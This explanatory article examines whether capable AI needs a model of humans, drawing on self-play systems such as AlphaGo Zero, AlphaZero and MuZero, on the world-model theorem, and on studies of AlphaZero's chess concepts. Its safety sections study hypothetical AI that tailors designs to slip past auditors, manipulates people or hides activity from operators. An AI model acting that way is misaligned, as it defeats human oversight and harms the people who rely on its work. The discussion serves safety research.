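# What self-play systems trained without human data show about AI without models of humans

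## Why would anyone want an AI that has no model of humans?

In AI research, a human model is information inside a system that lets it predict how people think, choose or react. Chatbots have human models. A chatbot that softens bad news, for example, has learned a lot about how people react to it, mostly from text that people wrote. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep powerful AI systems from doing harm, have argued that certain very capable systems would be safer without this information. Others doubt that anyone could build such a system, or that it would be very useful.

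In 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go, and AlphaZero, which taught itself Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. Both became stronger than any human player without studying human games. Some theorem provers and mathematical search programs have since learned without human proofs. If these programs became so skilled without modelling people at all, then an AI can be highly skilled without knowledge of people, at least in some domains.

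### The case against human models

The usual reference for the cautious view is *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Kumar, then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Garrabrant, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety. They distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to check whether they are getting it, such as approving a plan because it looks right. In their account, a human model captures the checking procedures.

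In their main example, engineers have built an AI with broad abilities at or above human level and want it to design mass transit for a new city. They are not certain it is safe, so they first run it in isolation on data for an imaginary city, then for stranger ones. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting metrics and arguments. Should the engineers now run the system on the real city and build what it proposes?

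Kumar and Garrabrant think that how far engineers can trust an AI's design for a city's transit system depends heavily on whether the AI models people. Without a human model, the AI works mostly from facts about transit, so a design that looks good to the engineers probably is good. An AI that models people may fit the design to the engineers' judgement as well as to the city's needs. The engineers would have trouble noticing where the two diverge, because their judgement is their only test.

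As a hypothetical example, suppose half of the candidate designs are good, and the engineers approve all of the good ones and 5 per cent of the bad ones. An approved design is then good with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.025), or about 95 per cent. If the system has some information about what engineers overlook, and 60 per cent of its bad designs pass as a result, that probability falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3), or 62.5 per cent, even though the engineers are just as careful as before.

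Kumar and Garrabrant call the missing element an independent audit. They express it in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The more information a system's outputs share with the auditors' way of judging, the weaker the audit is as evidence. Similarly, a student's exam mark is less informative if they prepared by practising on old papers instead of learning the subject, because the mark then partly measures skill at exams.

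Leaving human models out does not remove the problem, because engineers who reject bad-looking designs, debug the system and try again are still selecting for whatever gets past them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this slower selection from outside weaker than optimisation inside the system, which seems right. A human model gives a system the means to please its auditors, but for the argument to work, something in the training or the objective must also reward the system for pleasing them.

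Their other main worry is manipulation. A good psychological model of the people involved makes it easier for a system to break into a secure computer, hide an activity from its operators or talk someone into a bad decision. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore think that, among possible designs, systems that model humans are very close to systems that manipulate them, so a modest bug could turn one into the other. How much harm a bug can do also depends on what the system knows about. If a programmer gets a sign wrong, the system minimises what it should maximise. A system with an objective about abstract puzzles would then probably be useless, but one with an objective about human preferences would pursue what people most want to avoid.

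The idea is older than the 2019 essay. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an AI that becomes extremely good with material objects and technology but that its designers prevent from modelling minds in more detail than they approve. The entry calls this a very severe restriction. A commenter objects that developers would be unlikely to accept so large a loss of ability, and that a system that becomes dangerous once it starts thinking about people probably already has something deeply wrong with it. This objection is stronger against offering the restriction as a complete solution than against using it as one precaution among several.

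By 2021 Garrabrant put more weight on a different reason, which he said the essay had missed. Overseers may some day be able to inspect a system's internal workings and tell roughly what it is reasoning about. Garrabrant thinks they could plausibly learn to distinguish thinking about physics from thinking about humans. He is far more pessimistic about distinguishing harmless from manipulative thinking about humans, since both draw on the same knowledge. Overseers would therefore have some chance of detecting violations of a rule against all human modelling. He also acknowledged that a system that works out how to reason without human guidance may reason in ways that people find alien and hard to follow.

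### The case that capable systems will model people anyway

The opposing claim is that any capable system acting in the world would score better on its task with a model of humans than without one, because people are part of what it has to predict. Kumar and Garrabrant concede much of this, and expect that agents operating directly in the real world will probably need human models.

A theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, gives part of the claim a precise form. Their setting is an environment with finitely many states, in which an action $a$ taken in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with some fixed probability $P$. A world model is an approximation of all these probabilities. The agent receives goals such as "reach this state eventually" or "reach it on the next step", which can form sequences, and the length of the longest sequence is the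 goal's depth. An agent counts as competent up to depth $n$ with failure rate $\delta$ if, on every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable chance. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query such an agent can recover each probability with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For an even-chance transition and a failure rate of 10 per cent, that is about 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.024 at depth 1,001.

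The proof recovers information about the environment from the agent's choices, whatever the agent's internal design. Suppose an outsider wants to know how often pressing a button opens a door. The outsider asks the agent to choose between two goals: press the button 100 times and have the door open at most $k$ times, or press it 100 times and have the door open more than $k$ times. The agent's first move commits it to one goal, and a competent agent picks the likelier one. The outsider repeats the query with increasing values of $k$ and notes where the agent switches. If it switches near $k = 70$, the door opens about 70 per cent of the time.

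Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent pursuing only immediate outcomes need not contain a world model. Their main proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, although an outsider recovers a less accurate model from an agent that randomises.

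Neither paper concludes that capable agents model people, but an example in the 2025 paper shows how one might reach that conclusion. A maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it has to weigh the difficulty of the repair against its chance of finding the engineer. The engineer's movements are part of the environment, so a robot that handles many long tasks of this kind must encode something about them. If the environment also includes people who answer, object, buy and vote, an agent has to predict their reactions too.

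It is less clear how much the robot must encode. The error bound allows agents to miss rare events, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a world model need not capture every aspect of an environment. The robot could know that the engineer is usually in the workshop until five without knowing what would deceive her. The theorem also concerns only the environment in which the agent acts, so it gives no reason to expect a model of people in a system whose whole environment is a Go board.

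Another argument for the same claim concerns following instructions. In the discussion under Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, one commenter doubts that an AI could carry out orders well without being able to predict its user about equally well, since to "do no harm" it must anticipate what the user would count as harm. The reply is that an AI could make a burrito, avoid needless side effects and report any large ones for checking, without predicting what people would think about the long-term effects of AI-made burritos on society. The exchange ends without agreement, but it suggests that how much an AI needs to model humans for a task depends on how much of the checking people do themselves.

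Forbidding a system to model people may not work. *Epistemic exclusion*, another Arbital entry, considers an AI that must never know what is in someone's basement. If the basement affects other things the AI has to predict, the AI may construct something that is not technically a model of the basement but serves the same purpose. The entry compares this to building an excellent mathematician who never knows whether 333 is prime, and who must therefore also avoid adding up its digits or multiplying 3 by 111. It is easier to keep a system ignorant of people when nothing in its task depends on them.

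### Where self-play comes in

That makes games and mathematics attractive test cases. Garrabrant said in 2021 that one can make a Go program that does not model humans, and that related methods could plausibly extend to physics. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher then at DeepMind, added that this would have to happen in a simulated environment, and he doubted that such systems would be competitive. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) lists STEM AI, which is trained purely on science, engineering and mathematics, as a separate proposal.

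These programs use neural networks, reinforcement learning and self-play. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, which training adjusts to improve the program's outputs. In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions and receives a score, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. In self-play, a system produces its own training experience by playing against copies of itself or by setting tasks for them.

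Self-play needs a verifier, a program that decides whether an output is correct, to supply the score. In Go, the verifier applies the scoring rule. In mathematics, it can be a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks every step of a proof that people or machines have written as code. A formal domain is a task whose states, legal moves and success test come entirely from rules that a program can check. Playing Go and proving a statement that someone has already written in Lean both qualify, but designing a transit system does not.

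Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are neural networks that predict text. Their first stage of training, called pretraining, uses large amounts of mostly human-written text. Predicting what a person will write next is a way of predicting that person, so pretraining directly pushes the network to model humans. Self-play in a formal domain doesn't involve predicting human text. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly judged that an AI trained in a computer-generated world is much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video.

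Arguments from self-play often run together three things that can occur separately:

- Human data consists of records of what people did, wrote or judged, such as games, proofs and ratings, that developers use to train a system. It is narrower than human-derived input, which also includes the rules, axioms, problem lists and design choices that people supply. AlphaGo Zero used no human games, but people invented Go and wrote the program.
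- A human model is information inside the finished system. A network that learns to tell won Go positions from lost ones may train on positions from human games and still learn next to nothing about the players. Human data is also not the only possible source of a human model, since even an abstract puzzle carries some trace of whoever designed it.
- Pressure to model humans is a property of the task. A bargaining program that has only ever faced copies of itself may contain no human model, yet it would gain from one on the day it starts bargaining with people.

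With these apart, the argument from self-play to AI without human models has four steps:

1. Some systems became superhuman in formal domains.
2. They used no human data.
3. So they hold no human model and would gain nothing from one.
4. What is true of them is true of formal domains in general, including domains where the work is useful.

Garrabrant claimed less than this, since he was confident about Go and called the extension to physics plausible. The first two steps are claims about particular programs, which anyone can check against the published descriptions. The third contains two separate claims, because a system may lack a human model that would have helped it. The fourth generalises from a handful of programs to a class of tasks. Board games may be unusually favourable members of that class, because their rules determine which moves are legal and who has won.

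## How did AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero surpass humans without human games?

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid, each trying to control more of the board. DeepMind's original Go program, AlphaGo, learned partly from people. One of its networks learned to predict the moves of human experts before it improved through self-play. One version, AlphaGo Fan, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. A stronger version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

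*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that starts from random play and trains only on positions from its own games.

AlphaGo Zero improves because it combines a network with a search. The search looks through many continuations of a position and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. Training moves the network's first guess closer to the search's answer, whereas a program that merely imitated its own play would never get better. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

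### The training loop

The network takes in a position $s$ and produces two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s).$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network. The output $\mathbf{p}$ is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The output $v$ is a number between −1 and +1 that predicts the result for the player whose turn it is, with +1 meaning a certain win.

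The search method is Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programs had already relied on for years. It builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time. Each addition is a simulation with three stages:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated.
2. The network evaluates that position once and produces move probabilities and a predicted result.
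3. The program passes the predicted result back along the path and updates the average for every move on it. The sign flips at each turn, because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

In the first stage, the program picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have tried move $a$ from position $s$, and $\sum_b N(s,b)$ is the total over all legal moves $b$. $Q(s,a)$ is the average result of the simulations that tried move $a$, or 0 if none has. $P(s,a)$ is the probability the network initially gave the move. The constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets how much the search explores. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. As more simulations try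 a move, its second term shrinks and its average result matters more.

An example with invented numbers shows how the search can override the network. Suppose there are three legal moves, A, B and C, with network probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that $c_{\text{puct}}$ is 2. Before any visits, all three scores are zero, so assume the program breaks the tie by choosing A, the most probable move.

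| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried | Result returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | B | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.57 | B | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.69 | A | −0.3 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.80 | C | −0.5 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.75 | −0.05 | B | 0.6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.77 | −0.01 | B | 0.4 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.03 | B | 0.4 |

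In the fourth simulation, for instance, A has one visit and an average of −0.1. Three simulations have taken place, so its score is $-0.1 + 2 \times 0.5 \times \sqrt{3}/2$, or about 0.77. B has the better average by then, but the program tries A again because A has fewer visits and a higher initial probability. A does badly again. C does poorly on its only visit, and the program doesn't return to it.

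After eight simulations, A has two visits, B has five and C has one. The program turns these counts into search probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, with each move's probability proportional to $N^{1/\tau}$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how varied the play is. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.25, 0.625 and 0.125, so B is now the most probable move, although the network had given A the highest probability.

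In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. For the first 30 moves of a game, it chose moves in proportion to how often the search had visited them (a temperature of 1). After that, it almost always played the most visited move. It also added random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, so that the search might try even moves the network rated near zero.

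When a game ends, the program applies the scoring rule and labels every position in it with the result $z$, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If the network had predicted 0.1 in the example and the player won, it would be $(1-0.1)^2 = 0.81$. The second term measures how far the network's probabilities are from the search's. It equals minus the sum of each search probability times the natural logarithm of the network's probability for the same move. This gives about 1.13 in the example, and would fall to its minimum of about 0.90 if the network's probabilities matched the search's. In the third term, $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of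 the network's adjustable numbers, and $c$ is a small constant, 0.0001, unrelated to $c_{\text{puct}}$. This term keeps the numbers small and makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

After every 1,000 training steps, the updated network played 400 games against the best network so far. It replaced that network in generating new games only if it won more than 55 per cent of the 400.

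Early in training, the network's predictions are noise, and a search that relies on them is not much better. The scoring rule is the only part of the loop that is correct from the start. It gives the exact result of every finished game and of any simulation that reaches the end of a game. Everything the network learns about good and bad positions ultimately depends on those results.

### AlphaGo Zero's two runs

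Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero twice, each time from scratch. The first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, the program overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it won all 100 games of a match against AlphaGo Lee, with two hours of thinking time per player. AlphaGo Zero used a single machine with four TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48 TPUs across many machines.

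The second run used a network twice as deep, lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games. AlphaGo Zero then beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had beaten leading professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017.

Silver and colleagues report no match between AlphaGo Zero and a human. The evidence that it was superhuman is that it beat programs that had beaten the best humans. Its margins of victory were so large that the lack of a direct test hardly matters.

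AlphaGo Master used the same kind of network, learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero, but it started training on human games and kept some hand-designed features from earlier versions. AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 win shows that a program trained without human games could beat a very strong one that had started from them. It doesn't show how much the human games helped or hurt, since the programs also differed in other ways.

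### The network that learned from human games

Silver and colleagues made a more controlled comparison in the same paper. They trained another network on amateur games from the KGS Go server, using the same design as the network in the three-day run. They then tested both networks, along with the larger one from the 40-day run, on a separate set of professional games.

| Network | Training material | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
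|---|---|---|---|
| Human-trained | Amateur games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | Self-play | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | Self-play | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network was the best of the three at predicting professionals' moves. It also played better than the self-taught program early in training, but the self-taught program overtook it within the first 24 hours. In the debate about human models, the extra few percentage points of accuracy count as information about human players. The self-taught program became much stronger than the human-trained one without that information.

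The last column doesn't match the paper's main text, which describes the human-trained network as better at predicting who would win professional games. In the detailed results, that network has the larger error. A network that rated every game as even would have an error of 0.25 on this scale, so all three had learned something about who was winning, and the self-taught networks had learned more.

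There are reasons to be cautious about the comparison. The human-trained network learned from amateurs, and its training target gave full credit to the one move the player chose. AlphaGo Zero's target spread credit over several moves according to how the search had rated them, which is more informative. The search also kept improving during training, while a fixed collection of games does not. Some of the difference in strength may therefore come from having a better teacher, whether or not that teacher is human. Silver and colleagues give this as a motive for the project, since human data can limit the performance of a system that imitates it. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) likewise describe the program as free of the limits of human knowledge.

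The self-taught networks also predicted professionals' moves surprisingly well. With up to 361 points to choose from, they picked the professional's move about half the time without having seen a human game. This is probably because many positions have only a few good moves, and strong players of any kind will find them. A network can therefore predict a good deal of what experts do from knowledge of the game alone. The self-taught networks lacked knowledge of things that depend on the experts being human, such as their habits, fashions and characteristic mistakes.

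### AlphaZero

AlphaZero applies the same loop to chess and shogi as well as Go. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues made a few changes to fit more games. Chess and shogi games can end in a draw, so the network predicts the expected result, with a draw counting as 0. AlphaZero keeps updating a single network, with no 55 per cent test, and leaves out a shortcut that depended on the symmetry of the Go board.

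A separate copy of AlphaZero learned each game, using 5,000 TPUs to generate self-play games. Training took about nine hours in chess, 12 hours in shogi and 13 days in Go. These short times reflect the amount of hardware as well as the efficiency of the method.

| Game | Opponent | Result for AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, 2016 computer chess champion | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws |
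| Shogi | Elmo, 2017 computer shogi champion | Won 91.2% of games |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | Won 61% of games |

In Go, AlphaZero played the weaker of the two AlphaGo Zero programs, so the match does not show that AlphaZero was better than the stronger one, which trained for 40 days.

Conventional chess programs like Stockfish combined very fast search with rules for judging positions that strong players and programmers had refined over decades. AlphaZero had none of these rules and examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish. Its network directed the search to more promising continuations.

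The chess result was controversial when it first appeared. An early version of the paper, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, reported a 100-game match in which AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, thought the score meant little. Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, published his objections in full:

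- Both programs had exactly one minute per move. Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making it recognise critical moments and spend longer on them, and a fixed time made that work useless.
- The version of Stockfish was a year old.
- It ran with 64 parallel search threads, far more than its developers had properly tested, and with too little memory for storing positions it had already analysed. (The memory was one gigabyte.)
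- The two programs ran on such different hardware that Romstad considered any comparison between them dubious.

The American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura called AlphaZero's match against Stockfish "dishonest", according to Chess.com's report *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*. He objected that Stockfish had no opening book, a prepared store of good first moves that such programs normally use. He still thought AlphaZero would have won if Stockfish had had one, though by less.

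The 1,000-game rematch in the 2018 paper addressed most of these complaints. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, so Stockfish could manage its own time. According to ChessBase's *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last* (2018), Stockfish also had 32 gigabytes of memory for stored positions and a database of solved endgames. In additional matches, AlphaZero beat a newer version of Stockfish and a variant with a strong opening book.

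Romstad correctly predicted that normal conditions would produce many more draws. The proportion rose from 72 to 84 per cent. AlphaZero's share of the points, counting a draw as half, fell from 64 to about 57 per cent, so the first match had exaggerated its lead. But AlphaZero still won 155 games and lost six against a program that no human could beat, and Romstad had accepted from the start that both programs played at a superhuman level. The programs were built for different chips, so their hardware could not be fully matched. The match conditions and hardware do not affect the claim that AlphaZero learned without human games.

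### What people still supplied

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used no human data, but they did use a lot of human-derived input. Silver and colleagues list much of it themselves:

- The rules. The programs knew which moves were legal, what position each move led to, when a game was over and who had won. They used this information inside the search as well as when playing.
- The board encoding. The programmers presented positions as stacks of grids. AlphaGo Zero received 17 grids, showing each side's stones over the last eight positions and whose turn it was. AlphaZero's chess version received 119, including separate grids for each type of piece and for special rules such as castling.
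- Symmetries. A Go position keeps its value if one rotates or reflects the board. AlphaGo Zero used this to get eight training positions from each one it played. AlphaZero did without it.
- The network design. Both programs used convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors at every point of a grid. The particular design came from image recognition.
- The search method, which the programmers wrote and the programs did not learn.
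- Tuned settings, such as the size of the exploration constant, the amount of random noise and the speed of learning. An automatic procedure chose AlphaGo Zero's search settings to make it play well against itself. AlphaZero mostly reused them.

Some of these inputs added greatly to the programs' strength, which can be measured in Elo ratings. A 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75 per cent of games. After its 40-day training run, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185. The same network playing its first choice without search was rated 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan. In a separate test, Silver and colleagues trained networks of different designs on the same set of self-play games. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of network with the newer type added more than 600 points. Using one network for both move probabilities and predicted results, instead of AlphaGo Lee's two, added around 600 more.

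### Was it a blank slate?

The AlphaGo Zero paper describes the program as learning *tabula rasa*, or from a blank slate. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought this was seriously misleading. His *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) treats what a system can do as a function of its experience and its built-in algorithms, knowledge and ways of representing information. A true blank slate would have only a minimal learning algorithm and no built-in representations or knowledge, but AlphaGo Zero had substantial built-in algorithms, representations and knowledge.

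Marcus emphasizes the tree search most, which the programmers built into the system in full. He also points to the convolutional design, the symmetries, the rules, and the expertise of the people involved. Fan Hui was one of the AlphaGo Zero paper's 17 authors, and ten of the 17 had worked on the original AlphaGo paper, so they knew from experience what a Go program needed. When DeepMind moved on to chess, the researchers, not the program, recognized that chess lacks Go's symmetries and removed the shortcut that relied on them.

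He contrasts this with an earlier DeepMind system that learned to play Atari video games from only the pixels on the screen, the score and the possible joystick actions, without tree search. Marcus assumes that this system could not have mastered Go, and infers that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its success to its additional structure. He suspects that DeepMind tried the Atari system on Go and didn't report the failure, but offers no evidence. His inference is plausible without that suspicion, and AlphaGo Zero's rating supports it, since it was more than 2,000 Elo points higher with search than without.

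Marcus also argues that the results suggest only that the same machinery would work for other two-player games with strictly opposed interests, no chance and no hidden information. He sees less reason to expect success on tasks that differ more from these games. A program trained on one board size might even need to be retrained from scratch for another.

A partial reply came from a later DeepMind program, MuZero, although the paper that introduced it does not mention Marcus. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, removed the rules from the search. AlphaZero could work out the position after any sequence of moves because the programmers had given it a perfect simulator of the game. MuZero had to learn a substitute, which consists of three connected parts:

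1. A representation function converts the observed position into a list of numbers, the hidden state.
2. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible move, and produces the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
3. A prediction function takes a hidden state and produces move probabilities and a predicted result, as AlphaZero's network does.

To consider a line of play, MuZero applies the dynamics function once for each move, without consulting the real rules. In training, it takes a position from a recorded game and runs its model through the next five moves played. At each step it compares its predicted move probabilities with the search's choices, and its predicted result and reward with what happened in the game. The hidden state only has to contain what is useful for those predictions, so it need not resemble a board.

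MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Its learned model still worked well when searches ran about a hundred times as long as in training. The same method set a record for average performance across 57 Atari games. This answers two of Marcus's points. He had observed that AlphaZero could not learn the rules of a game, and he expected that a system able to play both board games and Atari would need more built-in machinery than the earlier systems built for each. MuZero handled both kinds of game with less built-in knowledge than AlphaZero.

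However, MuZero is evidence for Marcus's main point. Schrittwieser and colleagues kept the tree search, the convolutional design and nearly the same board encoding. When they replaced the search-based training with a standard method that used no search, the program learned the Atari game Ms. Pacman more slowly and ended with a much lower score. MuZero also still received the list of legal moves in the game's current position. And it learned by playing real games, so although the player no longer contained the rules, a person still had to write a program that enforced them and determined the winner.

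### Which inputs are about people?

Marcus was interested in how much structure an intelligent system needs to start with. For the debate about human models, the content of that structure matters more than the amount, because a program could have a great deal built in and still contain no information about people. Most of what DeepMind built in is not about people.

| Input | What it carries information about |
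|---|---|
| Rules and scoring | The game |
| Board encoding | The game |
| Symmetries | The game |
| Network design | Patterns in grids, including photographs and game boards |
| Search method | Games with alternating moves and opposed interests |
| Tuned settings | The game, the algorithm and the available hardware |

The rules of Go may reflect what people find interesting, since a game that bored everyone would not have survived. But it would be very hard for a program to infer from the rules how people play, what mistakes they make or how they react to losing, and its training would not reward it for trying.

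The search method comes closest to assuming something about another player, because the program has to consider the opponent's replies. It uses its own network for both sides, so the imagined opponent is a copy of the program. This works in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, because a move that works against the best reply will also work against any weaker one.

AlphaZero's settings may have included a little information about human play. The program declared chess and shogi games drawn if they exceeded a maximum length, which the programmers based on the typical length of a game. The 2017 paper does not specify whose games were used to determine that length. If they were human games, the limit reflected how long people's games usually last, but this would not help anyone predict a person's next move.

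The designers could also have introduced human knowledge through their choices. If they had tried many networks and kept the one that best predicted professional moves, they would have been selecting for information about people without training on human games. Silver and colleagues did measure how well each design predicted professionals' moves. Combining the two networks into one slightly reduced that accuracy but made the program much stronger, and they kept the combined network.

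## What did the self-taught players learn, and what did they miss?

DeepMind built almost no information about people into AlphaZero, but a trained network can contain far more than its designers put there. Researchers have looked inside AlphaZero and a similar chess program to find out what the programs learned. Others have found tasks and opponents that defeat programs of this kind.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

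*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) tests whether human chess concepts can be read from AlphaZero's activations, the numbers its network computes as it turns a position into an output. The paper defines a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position. A simple one gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. More complex ones score how safe the king is or how freely the pieces can move. McGrath and colleagues took many concepts from the hand-written rules that Stockfish 8 used to judge positions, and wrote 116 more themselves.

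For each concept, and for each layer of the network, they trained a probe. A probe is a weighted sum of the layer's activations that tries to reproduce the concept's value. Leaving out a constant term, training chooses the weights $\mathbf{w}$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_n - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1.$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_n$ is the list of activations for position $n$, and $c_n$ is the concept's value there. The last term adds up the sizes of the weights and pushes most of them to zero. This keeps the probe simple, so if it succeeds, the network has probably computed most of the concept itself. McGrath and colleagues trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. AlphaZero's network stayed fixed, so it learned nothing from those games.

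Many of the probes worked well. A score of 1 means that a probe reproduces a concept perfectly, and 0 means that it does no better than always guessing the average. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, reports a score above 0.75 for a probe that predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position from activations about halfway through the trained network. Probes for many concepts did badly on the raw board and on an untrained network. The board already contains all the information about a position, but training had rearranged that information into a form that a simple probe could use.

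AlphaZero also learned the concepts in a familiar order. McGrath and colleagues tried to predict its evaluation of positions from the difference in piece counts alone, which gives an implied value for each type of piece. After about 128,000 training steps, these values were close to the ones beginners learn from books. Material mattered early in training, while king safety and mobility became important later. Before seeing these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper, compared games between successive versions and noticed the same progression, with a crude grasp of material first and a better understanding of king safety afterwards.

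The probes detect correlations, so the network may be using something that usually accompanies a concept instead of the concept itself. They also find only concepts that researchers thought to test for. When McGrath and colleagues broke the activations into recurring patterns without using any human concepts, they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

The order of learning resembled a human beginner's, but AlphaZero's choice of openings did not follow human history. White has 20 possible first moves. Entropy, which measures how widely choices are spread, is $\log_2 20$, or about 4.32 bits, when all 20 are equally likely.

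| Player | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 4.32 bits, before training | 2.86 bits, after a million steps |
| Humans | 0.33 bits, games from 1400 to 1800 | 1.87 bits, top games at the end of the 20th century |

AlphaZero started by trying every first move, then narrowed its choices. In the oldest surviving human games, players nearly always advanced the king's pawn two squares, and later players gradually tried other first moves. McGrath and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven, because the historical games mostly come from experts, while AlphaZero's include games it played as a beginner.

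Different training runs also produced different preferences. In the Ruy Lopez, an old opening, Black has two main replies on the third move. Many experts now consider them equally good, but for years they thought one of them, the Berlin defence, was slightly worse, until Kramnik championed it. Of four AlphaZero networks, two gave the Berlin defence about 90 per cent of the probability and two gave it less than 10 per cent. When two moves are almost equally good, chance in training seems to have determined which one got most of the probability.

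### Concepts that were new to grandmasters

Probing with human concepts cannot reveal ideas that people don't have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, therefore let AlphaZero's own choices define the concepts. Their search for new concepts had four steps:

1. They collected positions from AlphaZero's games in which two late versions of the network, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. The better choice in such positions probably depends on something learned late.
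2. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected. They looked for a short list of weights on the activations that scored the chosen line at least as high as the rejected ones at every step. Each such list was a candidate concept.
3. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of a candidate and checked whether it then found the stronger version's moves in new examples. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
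4. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from activations produced by AlphaZero's games than from activations produced by human games. This removed another 27.1 per cent of those that remained.

They then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, thanks the players by name: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same three or four concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

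| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Of the 13 concepts in the study, they improved on eight, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the king and allowed White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later for a long-term advantage. Chess players know each of these ideas, but this use of them was new. The grandmasters who commented on the puzzles called some of AlphaZero's moves "something new" and "not natural".

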